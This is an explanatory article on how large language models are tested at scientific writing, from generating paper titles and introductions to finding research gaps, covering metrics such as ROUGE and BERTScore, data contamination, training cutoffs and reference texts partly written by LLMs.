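# Testing large language models on scientific writing, from paper titles to research gaps

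## The writing tasks and how a test of them works

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write new text in response to written instructions. Scientists use them for much of the writing around research, such as titles, tighter abstracts, and first drafts of introductions or paragraphs on earlier studies. They sometimes also ask them whether anyone has studied a question before. Researchers use benchmarks to test how well the models do this work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models on the same material.

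Published papers are a convenient source of scientific writing tasks because they already contain human answers to many of them, such as a title for the abstract or an introduction to the study. A tester can hide the human answer, ask a model for its own, and compare the two. How useful the comparison is depends heavily on the task.

### Compressing, placing and judging

In a compression task, the model receives a finished paper and writes something shorter from it, such as a title, an abstract or a conclusion. The paper contains everything the model needs. When the model fails, it usually leaves out the main point or changes it, for instance by stating a tentative finding as a firm one.

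In placing tasks, the model relates a paper to other work by writing an introduction that explains why the study was worth doing given earlier research, a related-work section, or a reference list. The paper itself does not contain all the information needed, so the model must also use documents the tester supplies, a search, or what it retains from training. It can therefore make new kinds of error, such as citing a paper that does not exist or crediting a real paper with a result it never reported.

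Judging tasks concern a whole field. In one, a tester asks a model to find research gaps, which are things the field does not yet know or has not yet tried. Some gaps are explicit, meaning a paper states them outright ("no study has followed these patients beyond a year"). Others are implicit, and a reader has to infer them from what a set of papers covers and leaves out. In the other judging task, a researcher brings a question and the model has to say whether it is still open.

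The tasks overlap a little. Most introductions end by naming the gap that the study fills, so drafting a good one also requires some judgment.

### One paper as an example

In *Automatic Generation of Titles for Research Papers Using Language Models*, Rehman, Sanyal and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave several models the abstracts of 348 test papers from four journals, without the titles. One of the papers, published in a social science journal in 2023, was about waste at rural hospitals in Zimbabwe. The prompt for the larger models asked for a concise title of at most 20 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). The researchers then compared each generated title with the published one. The published title is the reference text, the standard against which the tester scores the model's text.

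PEGASUS-large, a fairly small model built for summarization, generated the title "Environmental health risks associated with solid waste management at rural hospitals in Zimbabwe". The published title is the same except that it also names the district, Chirumanzu. LLaMA-3-8B, a larger general-purpose model from Meta, wrote several sentences of summary and broke off when it reached the length limit. After further training, it produced a proper title that named the two hospitals in the study but left out the country.

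The two LLaMA results show why testers state the conditions of a test. The original model was tested zero-shot, meaning it got instructions and the input but no examples of finished work. A few-shot prompt would also have included a few worked examples, such as three other abstracts with their titles. The later LLaMA title came from a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on examples of the task, in this case 2,778 abstracts and titles from the same four journals. PEGASUS-large had the same extra training, so its near-perfect title is not a zero-shot result either.

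The easiest way to score the titles is with an overlap metric, which measures how much of the reference text's wording reappears in the model's text. ROUGE is the usual one. The PEGASUS title would score extremely high on it and the fine-tuned LLaMA title a good deal lower, although naming the hospitals isn't obviously wrong. BERTScore is meant to reduce this problem by comparing meaning, using a language model's numerical representations of the words. The tester can also have the titles scored by a person, or by an LLM judge, a language model that grades or ranks texts in place of a person. A separate check, for faithfulness, ignores the reference text and tests whether the source given to the model supports everything in the generated text.

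The Zimbabwe paper is a flawed test item for recently trained models because it has been public since 2023. A model's training data may have included the abstract and title together, so a perfect answer could come from memory. Contamination, the presence of test papers in a model's training data, inflates scores. Testers can guard against it by using papers that appeared after the model's training ended. If they fine-tune the model, they also need to keep the papers used for that extra training out of the test.

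The difficulty of the test also depends on what the tester removes. *AcademicEval* (Zhang, Han and You, 2025) applied the same procedure to titles, abstracts, introductions and related-work sections. When the task was to write an abstract, it removed the conclusion as well, since a conclusion tends to repeat the abstract and would have made the task easier.

### Why the comparison gets weaker

Even a title has many acceptable versions. Rehman and colleagues tested this on ten computer science abstracts. Three people with training in the field wrote their own titles without seeing the published ones. On ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, their titles scored between 27% and 41% against the published titles, while the fine-tuned PEGASUS model scored 51%. The model had trained on published titles from the same collection and learned their style, so its higher score doesn't mean it writes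 better titles than people do. The sample was also small, and the three human writers were current or recent master's students.

Still, the comparison is useful for titles. A title that nearly matches the published one is very probably good, and the average score across hundreds of papers will distinguish a model that writes titles from one that writes truncated summaries. On the 348 social science papers, PEGASUS-large scored 42% on the same measure and LLaMA-3-8B without extra training scored 23%, a difference readers can interpret without a panel of experts.

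The published text is a much less reliable standard for judging introductions. Two competent people introducing the same study would choose different earlier papers to discuss, put them in a different order, and perhaps disagree about which fact makes the study interesting. Low overlap with the published introduction is therefore weak evidence that a machine-written one is bad, and a fluent introduction with high overlap can still contain an invented reference. Testers respond by adding measures. In *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing*, for example, Garg, Shaik and colleagues (2025) scored machine-written introductions for faithfulness and correct citation as well as for wording and meaning.

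Results on placing tasks also depend on which sources the model can reach. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents against a published review of 102 articles on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had led that review, so the team knew in advance what a complete search should find. OpenAI's Codex, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, found 42 of the 102 articles, and 82 after the researchers logged in to their university library. Anthropic's Claude Code went from 15 to 79. The prompt was identical each time, so a tester who didn't report the login would have presented the effect of journal access as a difference in the AI's ability.

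Research gaps are even harder to test, because there may be no published counterpart to compare against. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the 102 articles, asked for proposals for future work, and compared the answers with those in the published review. Two of the tools came close on some topics. That is mildly encouraging, but the review contains only one team's proposals, and another team of meteorologists would have written a somewhat different list. If a tool proposes something the review does not mention, the published text cannot show whether the proposal is worthless or better than anything in the review.

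The direct way to test a proposed idea or research gap is to do the research. *Transforming Science with Large Language Models* (Eger, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Si and colleagues had 43 expert researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out assigned ideas, some from a language model and some from people. Reviewers who did not know which was which judged the results from the model's ideas less novel, less exciting and less effective. This one comparison took over 4,300 hours of expert work, and the models in it are no longer new. In sciences that need a laboratory, patients or a growing season, confirming a single gap can take years. *LLM4SR* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most systems for generating hypotheses avoid this work by having a language model judge validity in place of an experiment.

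Whether a question is open has a yes-or-no answer, but a "yes" is hard to verify because one overlooked paper is enough to make it false. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, got around this by taking 40 questions from papers that a 2026 conference had just accepted. He excluded each answering paper from the models' searches and limited those searches to papers available before the submission deadline. Peer reviewers had accepted the work as new, so there was good reason to think the questions had been open until that deadline.

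This test also uses the remove-and-compare method, but it removes a whole paper from the literature, whereas Rehman and colleagues removed the title from a paper. Removing a paper provides a right answer to compare against, but it has two drawbacks. Reviewers overlook earlier work too, so a few of the 40 questions may not have been as new as they seemed. The questions are also limited to ones that somebody went on to answer successfully, which are unlikely to be typical of those researchers bring to a model.

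### Where the tests came from

The procedure is much older than language models. It grew out of research on automatic summarization, which goes back at least to Luhn's IBM report *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958). Luhn's program scored the significance of words in an article by their frequency and distribution, then scored the sentences. It printed the highest-scoring sentences as an "Auto-Abstract", without writing any new ones.

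Title generation came to look like an extreme case of the same problem. In 2001, Jin and Hauptmann's *Automatic Title Generation for Spoken Broadcast News* tested it in much the same way as it is tested now. They trained five methods on 21,190 CNN stories with human titles, had each method write six-word titles for 1,006 other stories, and counted the words shared with the human titles. One method reused the title of the most similar training story, and it got the most words right in the right order. Jin and Hauptmann attributed this to both sets of stories coming from CNN in the same year. The result was an early example of how much a score can depend on the similarity between training and test material.

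Systems for scientific papers came later. Putra and Khodra (2017), in *Automatic Title Generation in Scientific Articles for Authorship Assistance*, generated titles from abstracts in computational linguistics and chemistry, and knew of no earlier system to compare theirs with. Their word-overlap scores averaged between 0.11 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and student readers found the chemistry titles unacceptable. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *PaperRobot*, had one system write an abstract from a title, then a conclusion and future-work section, and finally a title for a follow-on paper. A biomedical expert who saw machine and human versions together chose the machine's abstract up to 30% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The expert chose the machine's follow-on title, which in effect proposes what to study next, at most 12% of the time.

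Gap finding has a separate origin, which Luo and colleagues trace to Swanson. He argued that "knowledge can be public, yet undiscovered" when nobody has brought the pieces together. In his scheme, if some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C, a program that reads both sets can suggest a link between A and C.

### The age of the published results

Most published tests describe models that people have stopped using. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, dated the newest identifiable model in each of 1,845 comparative evaluations published between 2023 and November 2026, many of them in medicine. The median age of that model at publication was 474 days. In 69% of the evaluations published in 2026, it was at least a year old, and where Gabashvili could identify a successor, the successor was already out in 97% of cases. Preprints, which researchers post before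 peer review, test newer models, with a median age of 218 days.

Age in days is only a rough guide to what a reader misses. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured capability directly, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper tested models about 10 points below the best one available at the time. On this index, 8 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its Claude Opus 4.5. Many papers do not give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that do, the gap was only 3.5 points, so its true size is uncertain. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, which makes the age of the model easy to miss.

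Rehman and colleagues' title study came out in 2026, but its main comparison includes a version of GPT-3.5 from late 2023, so its ranking of models was already out of date by then. Its finding that different people give the same abstract different titles does not depend on any model, so it still applies to tests run today.

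## Building the test set from published papers

Turning published papers into a test requires choosing the papers, splitting them into sections, deciding what the model may read, removing the answer from that material, and setting how recent the papers must be. Each decision changes what the final score means. AcademicEval, by Zhang and colleagues, handles these steps differently from the benchmark by Garg and colleagues, a set of introductions for a task they call Scientific Introduction Generation (SciIG).

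### Choosing the papers

Zhang and colleagues took their papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They moved from authors to their co-authors, then to the co-authors of those, instead of sampling at random. This gave them a network of people who have written together. They attached to each person the papers on which that person is first author, dropped people with no such papers, and kept the largest connected part of the network.

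The network supplies examples for few-shot prompts. A co-author's paper usually has a similar subject to the test paper, while a random paper from the same arXiv category may be about something quite different. However, people who write together often reuse their own background paragraphs, so a co-author's paper may contain sentences close to the reference text. Neither sort of example changed the scores much.

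The network also favours prolific authors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few active authors may have written most of the papers, and they plan to give them a lower chance of selection. Their procedure for adding new papers works against that plan, because it prioritises the new co-authors with the most recent output.

The first round produced 5,098 papers for the title and abstract tasks, 4,665 for introductions and 2,240 for related work. The related-work count is probably so low because many papers discuss earlier studies without a section of that name. Zhang and colleagues sorted the papers by date and kept only the newest 8% or 9% for testing, all from June and July 2024, which leaves about 460 titles and 180 related-work sections.

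SciIG has a simpler source, papers accepted at two 2025 conferences. Garg and colleagues used 800 from NAACL (computational linguistics) and 3,100 from ICLR (machine learning). Peer reviewers had approved every paper, and the 3,900 introductions represent a clearly defined but narrow population. Garg and colleagues stayed within machine learning because they could not easily recruit expert judges and, as machine-learning researchers, could judge the output themselves.

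Most other recent test sets also draw on computer science. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) contains 44,946 papers from four machine-learning and language-processing conferences held between 2020 and 2025. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) uses 51 papers, all from 2025 conferences in the same area. AcademicEval could in principle cover physics and mathematics, but the example titles and abstracts that Zhang and colleagues print all come from computer science. These conferences are convenient sources because they offer free PDFs, often with machine-readable abstracts. But machine-learning papers have their own habits, such as naming a system and listing contributions in bullet points, so a historian or a nurse can't conclude much from a high score on them. They would probably learn more from a test on fifty papers from their own journals than from one on all of SciZoom.

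### Cutting the papers into sections

Most PDFs contain nothing that reliably marks where a section starts, so programs guess from headings and layout. Zhang and colleagues used PyMuPDF, a software library that reads text from PDFs, to find headings such as "Introduction". Garg and colleagues needed more than the text, because they also wanted to give the model the papers that each introduction cites. They worked in five steps:

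1. They downloaded the PDFs from conference sites and arXiv.
2. They ran GROBID, a parser for scientific papers, to get each paper's title, abstract, introduction, authors and references as structured text.
3. They searched the introduction for citations with a text pattern, in forms such as "Author et al., 2023".
4. They used LLaMA 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, to match each citation to its entry in the reference list.
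5. They looked up each cited title in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, to get its abstract and authors.

Mistakes can enter at every step. For example, a pattern centred on "et al." can miss papers with one or two authors. LLaMA 4 Maverick helped build the test set by matching citations to references, but it was also one of the five models tested, and it did best overall. The overlap probably made little difference because the matching is mechanical, but using a model that isn't being tested would avoid it.

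The fifth step involved 59,619 lookups. Garg and colleagues matched 55,982 of them, which they report as 94.0%. Of the matched papers, 5,598 had no abstract, so the tested models had complete information on 50,384 cited papers, or 84.5% of the total. The 84.5% matters more, because a model that gets only a title and a list of authors has to guess what the cited paper found or rely on memory. Garg and colleagues also dropped 150 papers that had no matched citations. The loss is small, but the dropped papers are probably mostly ones that cite old or poorly indexed work.

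The longest "introduction" in SciIG has 13,675 words, more than the average for an entire ICLR paper in SciZoom (11,425), so the parser almost certainly ran past the end of the introduction and took in most of the paper. SciIG also contains an introduction of 42 words and an abstract of 6. Garg and colleagues attribute the very short abstracts, of which there are fewer than 60, to parsing errors. They describe the longest introduction as a challenge for the models, but it looks like a fault in the data.

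One bad item, a text of 13,675 words, raises the mean length of the 3,100 ICLR introductions by only about four words, to 771, but it has a much larger effect on the spread. The standard deviation is 414 words, so the squared distances from the mean add up to about 3,100 × 414², or 532 million. The bad item contributes (13,675 − 771)², or 167 million, which is 31% of the total. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 343 words.

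An error of this size is easy to spot, but it is harder to notice two paragraphs of methods at the end of an extracted introduction. A model that writes a proper introduction for that paper will lose points for leaving the methods out. A quick precaution is to sort the extracted texts by length, read the twenty longest and twenty shortest, and then compare a random fifty with their PDFs by eye.

### Deciding what the model may read

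To write an AcademicEval introduction, the model reads the title, the abstract and the rest of the paper. For SciIG, it reads the title, the abstract and details of the cited papers, but not the body. The AcademicEval task is closer to compression, since the model can restate the paper's results and discussion, while the SciIG task is closer to placing the new work among earlier research. Garg and colleagues justify their choice with the linguist John Swales's account of introductions, which first describe a research area, then identify a gap in it, then present the new work. The cited papers cover the area and the gap, and the abstract covers the new work. Leaving out the body also saves money and avoids more parsing.

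SciIG still gives the model part of the answer, because it takes the list of cited papers from the published introduction. Real authors choose from a whole literature, while the model receives only the 15 or so papers they cited. The test can therefore show how well a model writes about a given set of papers, but not whether it would have found them. AcademicEval's related-work task has the same limit. It also takes the titles and abstracts of cited papers from arXiv, so it leaves out books and journal articles that aren't posted there.

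The body of a paper can also contain the answer, so Zhang and colleagues removed the conclusion when the task was to write an abstract. SciZoom may have a similar leak, because Jang and colleagues gave models the full text and asked for an abstract, a list of contributions and a one-sentence summary. For 15,397 papers, the reference text for the contributions was the authors' own list. For the other 29,549, a program found no usable list, so a small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote one.

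Jang and colleagues describe removing abstracts, bibliographies and appendices from the input, but they do not mention removing the authors' lists. If the lists stayed in, a model could copy them. The scores are consistent with copying. On ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, with gaps allowed, the best model (Qwen2-7B) scored 42.1% against the authors' lists and 23.3% against the machine-written ones. Jang and colleagues correctly take this as a sign that machine-written targets are not easier, but copying would produce the same difference.

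A tester can also give the model no paper. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,940 tasks, four from each of 735 papers. Half of the tasks include no paper, and the rest are split about evenly between an excerpt and the full text. In one of the tasks without a paper, the model writes an abstract based on a described scenario. There is no study to check this abstract against, so the score mostly reflects how well the model knows the conventions of abstracts.

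| | AcademicEval | SciIG | SciZoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | arXiv, through a co-author network | NAACL 2025 and ICLR 2025 | Four conferences, 2020–2025 |
| Papers | 5,098 (2,240 for related work) | 3,900 | 44,946 |
| Model writes | Title, abstract, introduction, related work | Introduction | Abstract, contributions, one-sentence summary |
| Model reads | Rest of the paper, plus cited abstracts for related work | Title, abstract, details of cited papers | Full text without the abstract |
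| Dates | Test papers from June and July 2024 | Both conferences in 2025 | Split at 30 November 2022 |

### Contamination and the cutoff date

Contamination matters most for the papers a model has memorized, and models memorize some papers better than others. According to *LLM-Metrics* (2026), models tend to retain what appears often in their training data. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested 17 models with multiple-choice questions about 549 computer science papers. Recall tended to be better for papers that later received more citations, but the correlation was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Citation counts are therefore a poor guide to which test papers a model has memorized.

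The effect on scores can be large. *SHELF* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy on arithmetic problems fell by up to eight points when researchers replaced a well-known test with a new one of the same kind.

The usual defence is to test only on papers newer than the model's training cutoff (the date at which its training data end). This can fail because a paper may appear online months before its official date. Authors submit to ICLR in the autumn before the conference, and many post a preprint then or earlier. Garg and colleagues chose models with cutoffs before January 2025, but they note that this makes overlap less likely without ruling it out, because companies often keep their training data secret.

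*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) shows how to check for early versions. The researchers collected about 25,000 papers dated between January 2024 and October 2025 and screened them against arXiv papers posted up to the end of 2023. They then searched other sites by hand for early versions of 200 of the remaining papers and found one. That is reassuring, although with a sample of 200 the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

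Testers can also measure a model's cutoff themselves. *HindsightBench* (2026), which concerns decisions tied to particular dates, asks a model about past outcomes month by month and finds the point where its recall collapses. The method needs a check for guessing, because three small models guessed throughout and had no measurable cutoff. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) used titles to screen research papers for memorization before settling on a test set of 87 papers dated May to September 2026.

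Another defence is to keep replacing the papers. Zhang and colleagues designed AcademicEval to be updated every month or quarter. A program would check each author in the network for new first-author papers, add new co-authors, and remove old papers and inactive authors. The published scores come only from the first round, so anyone who wants this protection has to run an update first.

The mathematics platform MathArena already works this way. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), its maintainers regularly draw new questions from recent papers and retire old editions. They also compare each model's scores on editions from before and after its release. These scores have almost always been very close; a large drop on the later edition would have suggested contamination. Because a new edition may be harder or easier than the last, the tester has to rerun older models before comparing them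 with newer ones.

Some testers keep the test set private, as *M-GATE* (2026) does for a translation benchmark. Others add canary strings, as in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026). These are distinctive pieces of text that later reveal whether a training set contains the benchmark. Both measures protect tests built from papers less well, because the papers, including their titles and abstracts, remain public even if the tester hides which ones are in the set.

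### Taking the input away

A more direct check for memorization is to remove the source text and see whether the score falls. Zhang and colleagues tried this on abstracts by giving the model only the paper's title, instead of the title and body.

| Model | Input | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 70B | Title and body | 62.4 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | Title only | 57.4 | 18.8 |
| Hermes | Title and body | 62.2 | 26.1 |
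| Hermes | Title only | 56.7 | 19.3 |

Zhang and colleagues call these drops sharp and conclude that the models rely on the text they receive. The drops do show that the body of the paper helps, but LLaMA kept 92% of its BERTScore when given only a title of perhaps ten words. Either it had already learned the papers' contents, or BERTScore is high for any fluent abstract on roughly the right subject.

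The dates favour the second explanation. The test papers are from June and July 2024, and Meta released LLaMA-3 in April 2024, so the model can have seen only papers that were public much earlier in some other form. The score of 57.4 therefore mostly reflects the metric. To interpret it, and to judge whether the five-point fall from removing the source is small or large, a tester needs to know what a wrong abstract would score. Suppose the abstract of a different paper from the same field scored 50. The useful range would then be 12.4 points, and the fall would be 40% of it. If the wrong abstract scored 55, the same fall would be 68% of the useful range. Both baselines are invented, but a tester can easily get the real one by scoring each published abstract against one from another paper in the same field.

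A fall in the average doesn't rule out memory either. If a model had memorized a tenth of the abstracts and could write them out from their titles, its score on those papers would not drop. If its score on the rest dropped by 5 points, the average would still drop by 4.5, which would look almost normal. It is better to look at papers one by one and inspect those where the title-only score nearly matches the normal one. It also helps to run the title-only test on similar papers from before and after the model's cutoff. If the model does clearly better on the older group, memory is the likely reason.

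Garg and colleagues ran a similar test on SciIG. When they removed the abstract and the cited papers from the input, LLaMA 4 Maverick's BERTScore fell only from 0.845 to 0.832, but the share of the original citations that the model reproduced fell from 56% to 9%. These BERTScores are not comparable with AcademicEval's, because Zhang and colleagues computed theirs with a different underlying model. Citations are a better test of whether a model remembers a paper, because it can write plausible general prose from a title but can hardly guess a whole reference list.

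Numbers are also useful for testing whether a model remembers a paper. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 papers and what effect size each had reported. The model claimed to recall 14 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the published value. A model's claims about its own memory are weak evidence, so a tester should ask for a detail that can be checked.

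### How a cutoff ages

A cutoff date protects a test only against models trained before it. *ResearchGym* (2026) accepted only papers from conference proceedings released after January 2025, because the leading models of August 2025 had a training cutoff of 30 September 2024. That was sound for those models, but it offers little protection against a model trained in 2026. AcademicEval's papers from the summer of 2024 are older still. Adding a new model to an old results table therefore changes the test, and readers can't see this unless the table gives each model's cutoff beside the dates of the papers.

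*RPC-Bench* (2026) tests how well models understand papers and reserves those from 2024 for testing. It argues that if memory explained the results, each newer model would score higher than the one before, which did not happen. This argument is weak because newer models also differ in size and training, and a small recent model may well remember less than a large older one.

SciZoom offers the largest comparison across time. Jang and colleagues split their papers at 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, into 16,754 earlier papers and 28,192 later ones. Two models from 2023 scored lower on abstracts for the later papers, with Mistral-7B v0.1 losing 3.6 ROUGE-L points and Qwen-7B losing 4.1. Qwen2-7B, from 2024, scored 2.3 points higher on contributions for the later papers. Jang and colleagues suggest that newer models have adapted to the way people have written since ChatGPT.

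Memorization could also explain the pattern. All the earlier papers were public by the time these models were trained, but the two 2023 models cannot have been trained on papers from 2024 or 2025. Qwen2-7B may have been trained on more of the later papers. Length could explain the pattern as well, since the later papers average 13,940 words, compared with 9,441 for the earlier ones. Jang and colleagues cut text from papers that exceeded a model's input limit, so they cut more from the later papers for models with short limits.

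SciZoom can't separate these explanations because it uses the same dividing date for every model. Isolating memory would require dividing the papers at each model's own cutoff and matching the two groups for length. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have seen some test papers, and they say this makes their evaluation conservative. But memory raises scores, so it would make the newer models look better than they are.

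### When a language model helped write the reference text

Choosing recent papers reduces contamination but raises the chance that an LLM wrote part of the reference text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates how common this is from 1.2 million biomedical papers. It uses 379 words that became markedly more frequent after ChatGPT, and projects from 2018 to 2022 data how often people would have used them without LLMs.

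The word "these", for example, appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the earlier trend predicted 33%. Even if every LLM-edited abstract contained the word, LLMs must have edited at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%, of abstracts to explain the excess. Combining many such words raises the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers for that month. People may pick up these words from reading LLM text, which would make the estimates too high. In 2025 as a whole, the figures ranged from 28% of papers with a first author in the UK to 85% in South Korea.

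Computer science had the same problem when Zhang and colleagues collected their test papers. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that LLMs had substantially changed about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. At that rate, LLMs would have partly written roughly 100 of AcademicEval's 460 test abstracts. In SciZoom, the share of abstracts containing "existing methods often" rose tenfold after ChatGPT, although it is still under 1%, and cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% less frequent.

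This matters for scoring because a machine-like style scores higher if the reference text came partly from a model. SciZoom's contribution lists are an extreme case, since a language model wrote 66% of them. Jang and colleagues had two people check the lists for 50 of those papers, and the checkers found no unsupported claims. Their ROUGE-L scores rank the six smaller models differently depending on whether authors or a model wrote the reference, although they state that the ranking is the same. LLaMA-3-8B comes second on the authors' lists and fifth on the machine-written ones, and only three of the six models keep their places.

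Testers can avoid machine-written references by using papers published before ChatGPT, but those papers are almost certainly in the training data. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released up to December 2025 write titles for 2,000 abstracts from January to October 2022. Newer models' titles were closer to the real ones by ROUGE, but BERTScore showed no such trend. They warn that greater similarity doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Memorization is one possible reason for the ROUGE result, since the real titles had been public for years when the newest models were trained.

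No single date rules out both memorization and machine-written reference text. A tester can use two sets of papers, one from before November 2022 and one from after the model's training cutoff, and report the scores separately. If one model beats another on both sets, neither problem is likely to fully explain the difference.

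## Scoring titles against the ones authors chose

Titles are short enough to score by hand, so readers can easily check what the usual metrics measure. A title can get a perfect score on these metrics while claiming the opposite of what the study found.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1 starts from the number of words that the generated title shares with the reference title. A word that occurs twice in one title and once in the other counts once. The tester divides this number in two ways:

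- precision = shared words / words in the generated title
- recall = shared words / words in the reference title

The usual score, F1, combines them:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For ROUGE-1, F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two titles. Some papers report precision or recall alone, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same measure.

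ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest sequence of words that appear in both titles in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three scores run from 0 to 1, though most tables give them as percentages.

A generated title loses points for being longer than the reference, even if it is accurate. Sebo, Nie and Wang (2026) had ChatGPT-4.0 write titles for 50 medical abstracts, including one from a paper called "Physical activity and risk of stroke in women". ChatGPT repeated those eight words and correctly added "a prospective study in the Nurses' Health Study cohort". Recall is 8/8, but precision is 8/17, so F1 is 2 × 8 / (17 + 8), or 0.64.

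### A false title with a perfect score

Another paper in the set is about how often young people who take growth hormone develop diabetes or a milder blood sugar problem. ChatGPT's title for it begins "Growth hormone treatment in children and risk of diabetes" and ends "increased incidence of type 2 but not type 1 diabetes mellitus". Sebo and colleagues checked all 50 ChatGPT titles against the abstracts and found no factual errors.

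Suppose a tester uses ChatGPT's title as the reference, and a second model writes the same title with the two numbers swapped. It now ends "increased incidence of type 1 but not type 2 diabetes mellitus", which reverses the finding. The scores work out as follows:

1. For ROUGE-1, both titles consist of the same 20 words. Precision and recall are both 20/20, so the score is 1.00.
2. For ROUGE-2, 20 words make 19 neighbouring pairs. The swap turns "2 but" and "1 diabetes" into "1 but" and "2 diabetes". The other 17 pairs, including "type 1" and "type 2", occur in both titles, so the score is 17/19, or 0.89.
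3. For ROUGE-L, the longest sequence in the same order leaves out the two numbers. That leaves 18 words of 20, so the score is 0.90.

In a real test, the reference would be the published title. It has 16 words if "growth-hormone" counts as two, and it shares 10 of them with ChatGPT's 20-word title, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 10 / (20 + 16), or 0.56.

| Title scored | Reference | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
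|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped title (false) | ChatGPT's title | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT's title (true) | Published title | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Swapped title (false) | Published title | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The true and false titles get the same scores on all three measures because the published title mentions neither type of diabetes. A tester could not use ROUGE to choose between them.

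The danger is greater when titles state results. The published title names a topic and a group of patients, so there is little in it to reverse. In 21 of the 50 titles, ChatGPT emphasized outcomes more than the original authors did. One stated that Canada "lags behind" other countries in approving drugs, and another that cabin location was not associated with seasickness. A tester who scores titles like these with ROUGE should also have someone check every number, negation and comparison against the abstract.

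### Comparing meanings and names

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a long list of numbers that depends partly on the surrounding words. It matches each word in the generated title with the word in the reference title that has the most similar list, and precision is the average of these similarities. Recall is calculated the same way, starting from the words in the reference title, and F1 combines the two as before. "Children" would get partial credit when matched with "adolescents", whereas ROUGE gives none.

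Every word in the swapped diabetes title still has an exact match in the reference. The changed context around the words would lower its BERTScore a little, but probably not enough to notice in an average over hundreds of papers.

The useful range of BERTScore is also narrow. Rehman and colleagues, whose study supplied the Zimbabwe example, asked ChatGPT for rhyming titles for ten computer science papers. These titles shared no pair of neighbouring words with the authors' titles and scored 13% on ROUGE-1, but their BERTScore was 83.5%. The best model in the main test on computer science papers scored 90.4%, so one point of BERTScore is about a seventh of the gap between the rhyming titles and the best model's titles.

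ROUGE and BERTScore both ignore the abstract, so they cannot show whether a model has added something from outside it. Entity precision is meant to catch such additions. Entities are the specific things a text names, such as diseases, places and methods, and a program picks them out automatically:

- entity precision = entities in the generated title that also occur in the abstract / all entities in the generated title

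The tester can also compare the entities in the generated title with those in the published title, using precision, recall and F1 defined the same way as for words. Rehman and colleagues made both comparisons.

Entity precision can be too strict. For the Zimbabwe paper, the fine-tuned LLaMA model wrote out the names of two hospitals that the abstract abbreviated. Rehman and colleagues judged the full names correct, but a program that matches text would not find them in the abstract. Entity precision can also be too lenient. The swapped diabetes title would probably score 100%, because the abstract presumably names both types of diabetes. A low score is a reason to read the title, but a high score doesn't show that the title is true.

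### Six models on computer science titles

Rehman and colleagues ran their main test on CSPubSum, a collection of 10,147 computer science papers, using 8,120 for training and 1,013 for testing. They compared three small text-generation models (T5-base, BART-base and PEGASUS-large), LLaMA-3-8B with and without fine-tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they tested zero-shot. All scores are percentages.

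| Model | Fine-tuned | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Entity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS-large | Yes | 46.75 | 90.35 | 98.13 |
| BART-base | Yes | 45.70 | 90.21 | 97.44 |
| T5-base | Yes | 44.25 | 89.90 | 97.10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | No | 42.81 | 88.66 | 92.73 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Yes | 40.80 | 89.99 | 78.95 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | No | 28.40 | 86.34 | 67.70 |

PEGASUS-large beat GPT-3.5-turbo by 3.94 points on ROUGE-1. Titles in this collection average about 12 words, so one more word in common with the author's title adds about 2/24, or 8 points, to the score. PEGASUS's lead is therefore about half a word per title, which it could easily have gained by learning the collection's usual phrasing.

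The ranking also depends on the metric. GPT-3.5-turbo scored two points higher than the fine-tuned LLaMA on ROUGE-1 and more than a point lower on BERTScore. Rehman and colleagues found no invented content in the titles they read by hand, although the fine-tuned LLaMA's entity precision was only 79%, which suggests that about a fifth of the things it named were invented. They attributed the larger models' low scores to new words that kept the meaning. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because they read only a few titles.

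A second test applied the models, without further training, to 1,000 papers from LREC-COLING 2024, a language technology conference. PEGASUS-large scored 49.85 on ROUGE-1 after training on computer science papers and 47.64 after training on social science papers. GPT-3.5-turbo scored lower on ROUGE-1, at 45.16, but its BERTScore of 89.54 was slightly higher than that of either PEGASUS-large version.

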